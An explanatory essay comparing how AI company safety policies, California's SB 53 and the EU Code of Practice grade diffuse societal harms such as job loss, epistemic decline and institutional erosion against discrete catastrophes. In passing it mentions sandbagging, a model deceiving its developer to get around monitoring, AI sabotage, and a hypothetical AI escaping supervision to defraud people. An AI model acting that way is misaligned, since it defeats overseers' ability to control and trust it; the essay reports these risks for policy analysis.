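# Measuring Diffuse Societal Harm Alongside Discrete Catastrophe in AI Risk Frameworks

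## What makes a harm diffuse

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that state which harms the companies want to prevent and what they will do when a model comes close to enabling one. Some governments now require such policies by law. Most of these texts measure severe harm in deaths and money. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident.

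A discrete catastrophe is severe harm from an identifiable event with a place, a date and a countable toll. AI may also cause diffuse harm, which spreads over many people, a long period or a shared institution and isn't confined to a single event. For example, courts may lose their independence over a decade, voters may come to know less about their own elections, and firms may shed workers a few at a time. Grading such harm alongside an attack or an explosion first requires understanding what sets it apart, and explaining that takes some of the vocabulary of risk.

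### Risk, severity and thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. Article 3 of the EU AI Act (European Commission text) uses much the same definition. A meteor strike on a capital city would be very severe but is very unlikely, while a typing error at a tax office is very likely but does little harm.

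It is easy to confuse how severe a slow harm is now with how severe it could become. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a table of AI risks that describes "social cognition and structural risks", a class that includes changes to employment and education, as limited current harm that accumulates over time. This description rates the harm so far but leaves open how bad the accumulated harm would be. The table's entry for catastrophic risks does mention their potential consequences, so the comparison is not quite fair.

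To grade severity, an assessor needs a severity scale, which is an ordered set of classes of outcomes. The classes can be exact numbers, ranges (for example, 10,000 to 100,000 deaths) or words such as "severe". Koessler and colleagues give deaths, injuries and economic damage as examples of what a severity scale can measure, but their definition does not limit severity to these, and they list societal disruption among the harms they have in mind.

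AI policy uses several kinds of threshold that are easy to confuse. A harm threshold is a quantity of harm, such as 50 deaths, above which a framework treats a risk as severe, regardless of how likely that harm is. A risk threshold also takes likelihood into account. In an example that Koessler and colleagues take from the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

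OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets both a harm threshold and capability thresholds. Its threshold for "severe harm" is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Because OpenAI cannot wait for such harm to occur, it tests each model for "High" and "Critical" capabilities that would make the harm more likely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity: with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The announcement was based on Astra's capabilities and did not depend on anyone having been harmed.

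Companies rely on capabilities because they are easier to test than risks. But capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, because harm also depends on who uses a model and how well society has prepared. They are probably a worse proxy for harm that comes from ordinary use by millions of people, because a model does not have to be exceptionally capable to replace clerks or flatter its users.

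### Five features

A diffuse harm can have five features: many victims who each lose a little, slow onset, many causes, damage to a shared institution, and no single incident. These features often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A harm can be diffuse because it is spread as small losses across many people. If an unfair AI pricing tool cost each of 5 million people $200, the total would be $1 billion, the same sum as in OpenAI's framework, but hardly anyone would have lost enough to hire a lawyer. In *Beyond the individual*, a study of AI and EU law, Smuha (2021) calls this the threshold problem, where the threshold is the point at which a complaint is worth its cost. Victims are often unaware of the harm because they cannot see how the system works or that a company is using it. They may also have agreed, for some personal gain, to a practice whose harms fall partly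 on other people.

Slow onset means that the harm appears well after the practice that caused it began. The delay hides both the harm and its link to the practice. It also makes it difficult to establish the baseline, which is the state of the world without the AI system, against which analysts measure the harm. After an explosion, the day before can usually serve as the baseline, but after eight years of change in a labor market, analysts can only estimate what the market would have looked like without the system.

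Many causes may contribute to one harm at several levels. Smuha describes components from different makers that interact within one AI system, different people who shape a decision within one organization, and networks of organizations that use similar systems. There may be no single problematic cause. Causes can be hard to identify even when only one user and one chatbot are involved. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that if a person grows more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to the assistant because of it, or both. They cite a four-week trial of extended chatbot use in which the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because the researchers did not randomize the amount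 of use, the trial could not settle which way the influence ran.

Damage to a shared institution harms even people who never deal with the AI system. When officials or judges rely on recommendations that they lack the knowledge to check, the person before them may suffer an unjust decision. But in Smuha's account, people who never go to court are harmed too, because the integrity of the justice system also matters to them.

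The absence of a single incident is the hardest feature to fit into existing frameworks. Li and colleagues imagine a user who has fallen out with somebody and keeps asking an AI assistant whether this shows that other people are untrustworthy. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who inspected any one reply would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the assistant keeps confirming the same story, and the user finds it harder to consider other readings. The scenario is hypothetical, and Li and colleagues add that repetition can also teach and support people, so an assessor has to name an adverse outcome before calling a change harmful.

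These features are not equally important. A rule that counts harm per incident can handle many victims or many causes, but it cannot count harm that occurs without an incident. A harm is therefore diffuse only if no single event contains it and it is spread over people, time or an institution. Diffuse harms usually also have many causes, which matters mainly when someone asks who is responsible.

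### Neighboring ideas

Several established distinctions are similar to this one, including the British government's division of risks into acute and chronic. The best known in AI law is probably Smuha's, between individual, collective and societal harm. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of color. A person the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the group. Societal harm is damage to the interest everyone shares in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including people the system never scans. Smuha holds that this interest goes beyond the sum of individual interests. If so, adding up personal losses will leave out part of the damage.

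Smuha's categories concern whose interest suffers, while "diffuse" describes how a harm is spread. The two overlap because, on Smuha's account, societal harm typically builds up through repetition and appears late. But the pricing tool above does diffuse harm that is collective rather than societal, and a coup that removes an elected government overnight does societal harm in a single event. Smuha also counts only wrongful setbacks as harm, and a firm that lawfully replaces its staff with software may wrong nobody. Diffuse harm has to include such cases if it is to include lost jobs at all. In *Collective Societal Risks*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside EU rules, which concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm.

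Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed a structural perspective on the causes of risk. Analysts had been sorting AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In many situations, changing one person's behavior would barely reduce the risk.

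Job displacement fits this description, since it needs neither an accident nor a misuser. Nuclear war also fits if AI makes missile submarines easier to find and so tempts states to strike early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also find structural pressure behind a fatal crash in 2018. An Uber self-driving car failed to brake because engineers, anxious to impress a new chief executive, had turned off its emergency braking. Structural causes can thus lead to a discrete catastrophe, while a sustained propaganda campaign is misuse and may do diffuse harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay, adds that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries, which is another reason to use "structural" only for causes.

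In its *Definition* of disaster, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) distinguishes sudden-onset disasters, such as earthquakes and chemical explosions, from slow-onset disasters that emerge gradually, such as drought, sea-level rise and epidemic disease. A glossary by Forus, a network of non-governmental organizations, comes closer to the idea of diffuse harm, describing a slow-onset disaster as one that emerges from no single, distinct event and often from a confluence of several. But UNDRR defines both kinds of disaster as a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or society, and diffuse harm can be much less disruptive. For example, courts that have lost some of their independence still hear cases, and elections among poorly informed voters still produce winners.

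### Hard cases

One way to test the definition on difficult examples is to ask whether an investigator could name one event without which most of the harm would not have occurred.

A pandemic that starts with the release of an engineered pathogen is a discrete catastrophe, even though it takes months to unfold and UNDRR lists epidemic disease as a slow-onset disaster. Slow onset alone does not make a harm diffuse. The definition does not really settle whether a natural pandemic is discrete. There was presumably a first infection, but if conditions were ripe, someone else might have caught the virus a week later. In either case, some of the consequences, such as lost schooling or lasting distrust of health agencies, may be diffuse although the death toll is not.

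Air pollution is a much clearer example. It comes from countless sources, each nearly harmless, and does its damage over years, so no single factory or day accounts for it. The only feature it lacks is damage to an institution. Smuha uses environmental harm as a model for AI's societal harm for much the same reasons, but notes that air pollution is easier to measure than damage to something like the rule of law. Air pollution also kills people, so a diffuse harm can be severe and still measurable.

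A bank run is a discrete event with many causes. Thousands of depositors cause it, each acting sensibly enough, and it damages an institution they all rely on. It is discrete because it happens to a particular bank in a particular week, and an accountant can add up the withdrawals. If people across the country then trusted banks a little less for the next ten years, that loss of trust would be diffuse, and the run would be one of its causes.

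As the bank run suggests, one chain of events can contain both diffuse and discrete harm. Li and colleagues say the same of AI, where a gradual process may include recognizable incidents and accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe.

### Three harms and four hypothetical cases

Three diffuse harms are prominent in debates about AI. Institutional erosion occurs when courts, election authorities and similar bodies gradually lose the independence, competence or public trust they need to do their work. Epistemic degradation is a lasting decline in a population's ability to form accurate beliefs about matters of common concern. Job displacement is the loss of paid work when employers use machines for tasks that people used to do.

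Four hypothetical cases help to compare these harms with a discrete catastrophe. All four are set in a country of 10 million people, 5 million of whom are workers.

1. Hypothetical case 1, the attack: an AI-assisted attack kills 60 people in a day.
2. Hypothetical case 2, jobs: unemployment rises by one percentage point a year for eight years as firms adopt AI.
3. Hypothetical case 3, knowledge: the share of adults who correctly answer basic questions about an election falls from 70% to 55% in five years.
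4. Hypothetical case 4, institutions: an expert index of the independence of courts and election officials, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.80 to 0.65 in six years.

Only the attack case gives a date and a number of deaths. In the jobs case, one percentage point is 50,000 people, so if the workforce stays the same size, 400,000 more people are out of work by the end of the eighth year than at the start. Some of them might have lost their jobs without AI. The knowledge and institutions cases describe a change without giving its cause, so AI could be responsible for all of it, some of it or none. They also rest on indicators. A wrong answer in a survey or a lower mark from an expert is a sign that something has deteriorated, but it does not measure how much anyone has lost as a result.

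## Casualty and damage thresholds in company policies and state laws

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company policy on catastrophic AI risk in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed with their own policies. These policies then served as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

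The amount of harm that counts as severe varies widely, from more than 50 deaths in California's law to thousands in one of OpenAI's policies. Diffuse harm is usually excluded by other conditions, such as the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, and rarely by the amount.

### OpenAI's two sets of figures

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at "thousands" of deaths or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage, far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. If those phrases mean at least 2,000 deaths and at least $200 billion, the threshold is about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for damage.

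The lower figures match those in California's law, but OpenAI's framework uses them as examples rather than a fixed limit. It introduces them with the word "including", so other foreseeable and material risks of severe harm can also count, and it names election interference as one concern. When OpenAI (2026) announced this framework, it said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the older framework's test to its model Astra and concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for the model to be released.

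A capability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it under the Preparedness Framework:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: in at least one plausible scenario, the harm reaches the threshold.
4. Net new: existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or in the same hands.
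5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI drew partly on a framework by Meta for these criteria. Three areas meet them: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies five areas that do not yet qualify but might contribute to severe harm. These include nuclear and radiological threats, as well as sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. None of the eight areas concerns jobs, public knowledge or the health of institutions.

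OpenAI's monetary threshold of "hundreds of billions" does not by itself rule out job displacement, as the case of eight years of rising unemployment shows. Suppose that each additional unemployed person loses $40,000 a year in wages. In the first year, when 50,000 more people are out of work, the loss is $2 billion. Over the eight years, workers lose 1.8 million worker-years of employment, or $72 billion, which is below the threshold. In a country 30 times as large, the same rise in the unemployment rate would cost workers about $2.2 trillion, which is above it. These are rough upper figures, because they assume that AI caused every loss and ignore what consumers and shareholders gain from cheaper production.

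The causal path is also plausible. Measurement is harder, because a test of whether a model can do a clerk's tasks does not closely predict how many clerks will lose their jobs, which also depends on wages, labor law and employers' decisions. Whether the harm is net new is debatable, because machines have long replaced workers, though perhaps not at this scale or cost.

The last criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is the most awkward. Eight years is not instantaneous, and retraining or unemployment benefits could make up for some of the loss. A slow harm can still qualify if it is irremediable, as might a loss of judicial independence that a country could not reverse. But the criterion treats harms of equal size differently depending on how quickly people feel them, at least where a remedy exists.

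### Anthropic's definition without a number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to refer generally to risks of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses legal definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

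A diffuse harm could meet this definition, which does not require an incident, a death or a sudden onset, but the harm would have to be very large. The decline in the institutions case would be a serious loss for the country's 10 million people but would hardly destabilize global systems. A similar decline in 40 countries might destabilize them.

In practice, however, four more specific thresholds shape what Anthropic does:

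- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- AI that has enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

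Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its benchmark for the severity of new weapons, and is concerned with those whose consequences could be comparable or worse. This lets assessors judge severity without agreeing on an exact number, and in principle someone could do the same for institutions by naming a historical collapse. COVID-19 also caused much harm besides deaths, although Anthropic does not specify which consequences it has in mind.

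Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to covering political harm, because Anthropic worries about "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". But the threshold concerns sudden shifts between states, so a gradual decline within one state would not fit easily. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic could change its list of threats without changing its definition. It must publish regular risk reports that cover at least the listed threats and explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. The open definition allows it to assess diffuse harm but does not require it to. Anthropic has changed the list before. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without giving a reason. They suspect that Anthropic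 had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

### California's definition, clause by clause

California's definition gives companies less discretion. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a more ambitious bill. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

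The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to one of two results. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

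- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

If lost wages count, the jobs case passes the $1 billion threshold in its first year. The knowledge and institutions cases cannot be compared with a casualty or damage threshold, because their harms are not measured in deaths or dollars. The first is a fall of 15 percentage points in correct answers about an election, and the second is a fall of 0.15 on an expert index.

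Property under SB 53 can be tangible or intangible, which presumably includes money and trade secrets as well as buildings. Future wages are probably not property if the employer can lawfully stop paying them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers more kinds of damage, since "economic damage" can include lost income. If job losses made more than 50 people seriously ill, their illnesses might count as injuries under SB 53, but the case would still have to satisfy the other clauses.

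The sentence is slightly ambiguous, but it is more natural to apply "arising from a single incident" to both deaths and property damage than to property damage alone. The same phrase introduces the list of things that the model must do. If the phrase did not apply to deaths, neither would the list, and any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would count.

None of the three diffuse cases involves a single incident, but the single-incident clause matters most for harms that would otherwise qualify. If an AI system escaped supervision and tricked 5 million people into paying $250 each, the loss would be $1.25 billion, and the act would be theft by false pretense, which the law lists. Whether it would be a catastrophe under the law depends on whether the campaign counts as one incident or 5 million. AGORA's copy of the law defines "critical safety incident" but not "incident" alone,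 so a court would have to decide.

The definition covers only harm from its listed causes. These do not include an employer lawfully replacing staff with software under ordinary supervision, or a voter relying on a chatbot's poor summary of a candidate's program. This requirement can also exclude a discrete catastrophe. If attackers use a model to plan a conventional bombing, then carry it out themselves and kill 60 people, the harm is large enough and comes from one incident. But the model has not given expert-level help with any of the listed weapons, so the attack falls outside the definition unless the model evaded someone's control.

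SB 53 applies to harm only if a developer's model materially contributes to it. Suppose that employers use models from ten companies and that each company's models account for a tenth of the job losses. SB 53 gives no figure for a material contribution, so it is unclear whether a tenth would qualify. Causal contribution is therefore the least certain ground for excluding diffuse harm, although it would probably cause the most dispute if a legislature removed the other grounds.

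Two exceptions in the law could also exclude some diffuse harm. The first covers risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It might apply to a chatbot that repeats false claims about an election from ordinary websites. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. If federal agencies lawfully used AI in ways that weakened election officials, that part of the institutions case would be exempt even if it met the rest of the definition.

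| Case | Quantity | Single incident | Type of damage | Listed cause | Material contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Met: 60 deaths | Met | Met | Depends on the weapon and the model's role | Depends on the model's role |
| Jobs | Met, if lost wages count | Not met | Probably not met | Not met | Unclear |
| Knowledge | No deaths or dollars to count | Not met | Not met | Not met | Unclear |
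| Institutions | No deaths or dollars to count | Not met | Not met | Not met | Unclear |

Deleting "single incident" would therefore cover the 5 million small thefts but none of the three diffuse cases. To cover the jobs case, a legislature would also have to add lawful automation to the causes and lost income to the types of damage. To cover the knowledge and institutions cases, it would need a way to grade damage that has no natural unit.

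The law's reporting rules rest on the same assumptions. Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reporting form must include the incident's date, which a company could not give for a gradual decline in what voters know. Some reportable incidents are much smaller than a catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a model and one person dies, the developer must report it. Even if nobody is hurt, it must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

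From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law requires no such regular review of "catastrophic risk", although the legislature can amend that definition at any time.

### The argument for narrow thresholds

There are good reasons to define severe harm narrowly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the California legislature have each given some of them, and together they suggest an argument like this:

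1. Safety policies should concentrate on the worst outcomes, because attention and safeguards are limited.
2. A threshold is useful only if people can measure how close a model is to it.
3. Legal duties should be clear enough for developers to know in advance whether they are complying.
4. Developers have no authority to settle political questions, such as whether a court has become less independent.
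5. Thresholds based on deaths and damage from single incidents satisfy these demands, and thresholds for diffuse harm do not.
6. Therefore, policies and laws should define severe harm by deaths and damage from single incidents.

Premises 1 to 4 are all reasonable. It is much less clear that they support premise 5.

#### The worst outcomes

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work addresses many lesser harms. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Focus is useful because safeguards take a lot of resources, and a company that treated every social problem as a potential catastrophe might protect nobody well. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated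 that a new system for monitoring its models during training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

But this is a reason to require a large amount of harm, not to require that it come from a single incident. Losing $2 trillion over eight years is financially worse than losing $1 billion in an afternoon, and a policy concerned with the worst outcomes should at least be able to compare the two. California's threshold of 50 deaths does not fit the premise very well either, since many ordinary disasters kill more people.

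A defender of these thresholds could argue that single incidents can cause greater harm at the extreme, up to human extinction, and that slow harms leave more time to respond. The risk of extinction is a strong reason to prioritize such incidents, but it does not show that diffuse harms are mild. Whether slow harms deserve weaker safeguards depends on how reversible they are, which is a separate question from how severe they are.

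#### Measurability

After an attack, deaths are easier to count than lost trust. But companies test models' capabilities before any harm occurs, so they have to infer the risk of mass deaths. An assessor tests whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen and, if it can, infers that mass deaths have become more likely.

Such inferences can be difficult for discrete catastrophes too. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its policy's change log that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it has since rewritten the threshold several times. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI also tracks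 AI self-improvement, although it describes the danger as a loss of oversight and control and does not estimate deaths or financial damage. Both companies evidently accept imprecise measurement when they think the stakes are high enough.

The premise is partly right. A laboratory test of a model's knowledge of pathogens gives some evidence of the danger before the model is released, but no comparable test would show how thousands of employers will react to the model over eight years. This makes diffuse harm a poor trigger for blocking a particular model. The lack of a pre-release test is a weaker objection to grading the harm as it develops, using employment records or repeated surveys, and to saying in advance how bad a given result would be.

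#### Legal certainty

Certainty about what counts as "catastrophic risk" matters because SB 53 penalizes developers for materially false or misleading statements about it, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable at the time. If the term included damage to democracy, a company's opponents could accuse it of lying whenever it called a model safe. When the Department of Technology reviews which developers the law should cover, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. It would be odd not to want similar clarity in the definition of catastrophic risk.

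However, the current definition is less precise than its figures suggest. Lawyers could argue at length about what counts as a "foreseeable and material risk", "meaningful human oversight" or "expert-level assistance". The threshold of 50 deaths is exact, but a developer has to estimate the chance of reaching it.

Some duties also require more precise definitions than others. A duty to report an incident within 15 days requires a fairly precise definition of an incident. A duty to publish how a company assesses its effects on employment requires much less precision, because the company can comply without deciding whether a catastrophe is under way. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A legislature could add a separate disclosure duty for diffuse harm without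 changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

Companies also don't need to keep their voluntary policies narrow for the sake of legal certainty. Anthropic already uses a plain-language definition in its own policy and keeps statutory definitions elsewhere.

#### Authority over political questions

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk until April 2025, when it removed the category. It explained that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations.

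This restraint has some merit. People disagree about whether a court reform restores balance or destroys independence, and AI companies were not elected to decide. A company that graded the health of a government might be grading its own regulator or customer, and could mark down officials who threatened its business or stay silent about those who bought its products. Job displacement raises a similar problem, since voters may reasonably accept some lost jobs in return for cheaper services.

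Developers already make political judgments. Anthropic has to decide what would disrupt the global balance of power, and OpenAI has to decide what counts as manipulating political views. Leaving institutional damage out of a severity scale is also a political judgment, because it directs a company's staff and money toward other harms.

A better response to the lack of authority is to divide the work. A legislature or public agency could decide which kinds of damage matter and how severe each grade is, and independent researchers could do the grading. Developers would supply data only they have, such as which tasks employers give to their models or how often users ask about elections. OpenAI could provide such figures without judging whether any court had lost its independence.

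## AI frameworks that name societal harm, and how they grade it

Most casualty and damage thresholds leave out harm to society, but several AI frameworks name it. A framework also has to grade the harm's severity and attach an action to each grade. If it only names the harm, its users won't know which cases matter most or what to do about them. Some frameworks skip the grading and attach the action to what a model can do.

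### What the EU's Code of Practice covers

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, names many more kinds of harm than California's law does. The Code is voluntary. Companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, although following it is not conclusive proof.

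Those duties concern systemic risks. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the firms that build on those models. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The Code turns these five kinds of harm into types of risk and gives examples for companies to consider. Of the three diffuse harms, lost jobs could come under economic security, poorer public knowledge under false content, and weaker election authorities under democratic processes. The Code's other examples include the concentration of power and risks to public mental health.

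That does not mean a company has to grade them. The company first lists the risks that its model could pose, then analyzes their characteristics and decides which are systemic. Besides the features in the AI Act's definition, which are essential, the Code describes six that contribute to a systemic risk:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialize quickly, perhaps before anyone can respond.
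- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A gradual loss of judicial independence could be hard to reverse and could trigger other harms. Its slowness does not exclude it, because speed is not an essential feature.

The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models is a bigger obstacle. If firms can replace clerks with models that are well behind the frontier, a company could argue that the job losses are not a systemic risk. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

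Companies that sign the Code must assess four risks whatever their own analysis finds:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. Loss of control over a model
3. Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
4. Harmful manipulation

Manipulation is the only one of the four that is mainly about people's beliefs and choices. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Because the distortion must be strategic, the definition covers only some causes of the knowledge case, in which fewer adults can answer basic questions about an election. A party's campaign to mislead voters with chatbots would count. Voters might know just as little if they stopped reading the news and relied on a chatbot's vague summaries, but that would not count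 because nobody set out to distort their beliefs.

Whether a company covers the wider democratic risks depends on its own analysis. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that some members of the European Parliament had objected to a draft of the Code because it made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final text partly meets the objection, since it requires companies to assess manipulation but not the other risks.

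### Severity without a common scale

The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of every risk they identify as systemic. They can choose the format, which may be a word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines likelihood with impact, or a range of probabilities alongside a range of damage in euros.

The Code does not define what makes a harm moderate or critical. Two companies could therefore give different grades to the institutions case, where courts and election officials lose some of their independence, without either breaking a rule. They could also grade the attack case differently, but both would be working from the same figure of 60 deaths. The Code calls for state-of-the-art estimation methods. A company could perhaps satisfy this by borrowing a scale that a government already uses for political harm, but the Code does not require it to.

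Risk assessment is tied much more closely to action. A company may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, then reassess the risks.

The company sets risk tiers to decide what is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, defined by what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company may add estimates of harm to these definitions but cannot use them in place of capabilities. A company could conclude that a manipulation campaign would do critical damage to an election and still release the model, if tests showed that the model was not persuasive enough to make such a campaign likely.

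For risks outside the compulsory four, a company may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. For job displacement, it might measure how fast its business customers are cutting staff, which no laboratory test of the model could show. This is probably the most useful provision in the Code for diffuse harm, but it applies only after a company decides that the risk is systemic. It isn't available for manipulation, which is one of the compulsory four and for which companies need a measurable level of ability.

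### Google's level for manipulation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has such a level, though a vague one. The framework covers the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and is built around capability thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels.

A model reaches Google's manipulation level if its interactions with people in identified high-stakes contexts can produce large and systematic changes in what they believe and do, and if one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. Google measures additional harm against a baseline without generative AI, so propaganda that people could have produced just as well by hand does not count.

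Google does not put a number on "severe" or list the high-stakes contexts. An election would presumably be one, but it is unclear whether a model would have to change a thousand votes, a million votes or the result. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

Even so, Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that reaches this level. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment by others, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends protecting the model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It doesn't recommend the costlier security that it does for models that could automate AI research, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly.

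Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower class for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google applies this class to weapons and to models that might undermine human control, but not yet to manipulation, so no level specifically covers a model that could do moderate damage to public debate.

The manipulation level also covers only misuse, where a threat actor uses a model to cause harm. It excludes a chatbot that accidentally misinforms its users and an employer who lawfully replaces staff with AI. Google mentions structural risks when discussing AI research, because faster research might reduce society's ability to manage AI, but it has no separate level for damage to jobs or institutions.

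### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded persuasion from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical", the maximum level of concern. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and, according to Goldman and Kahn, stopped assessing models for this risk before release. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even added persuasion to the areas it studies but does not yet track.

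Other outside experts disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that it seemed a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. But an AI safety researcher who asked not to be named found it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a chemical attack.

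The anonymous researcher has a good point about testing. Radsch's objection supports it, because if the danger depends on context, a test on average adults could miss it. But OpenAI can ban and investigate political manipulation without deciding how bad a successful campaign would be. Someone still has to decide that to compare such a campaign with a cyberattack.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, a public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It estimates probability and severity for the same three risks, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

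This appears to fall short of the Code, which requires a severity estimate and a measurable tier for all four compulsory risks. The full framework may contain more than the public summary. But uncertainty alone cannot explain the gap, because OpenAI published its tiers for loss of control even though it also calls most of those exploratory.

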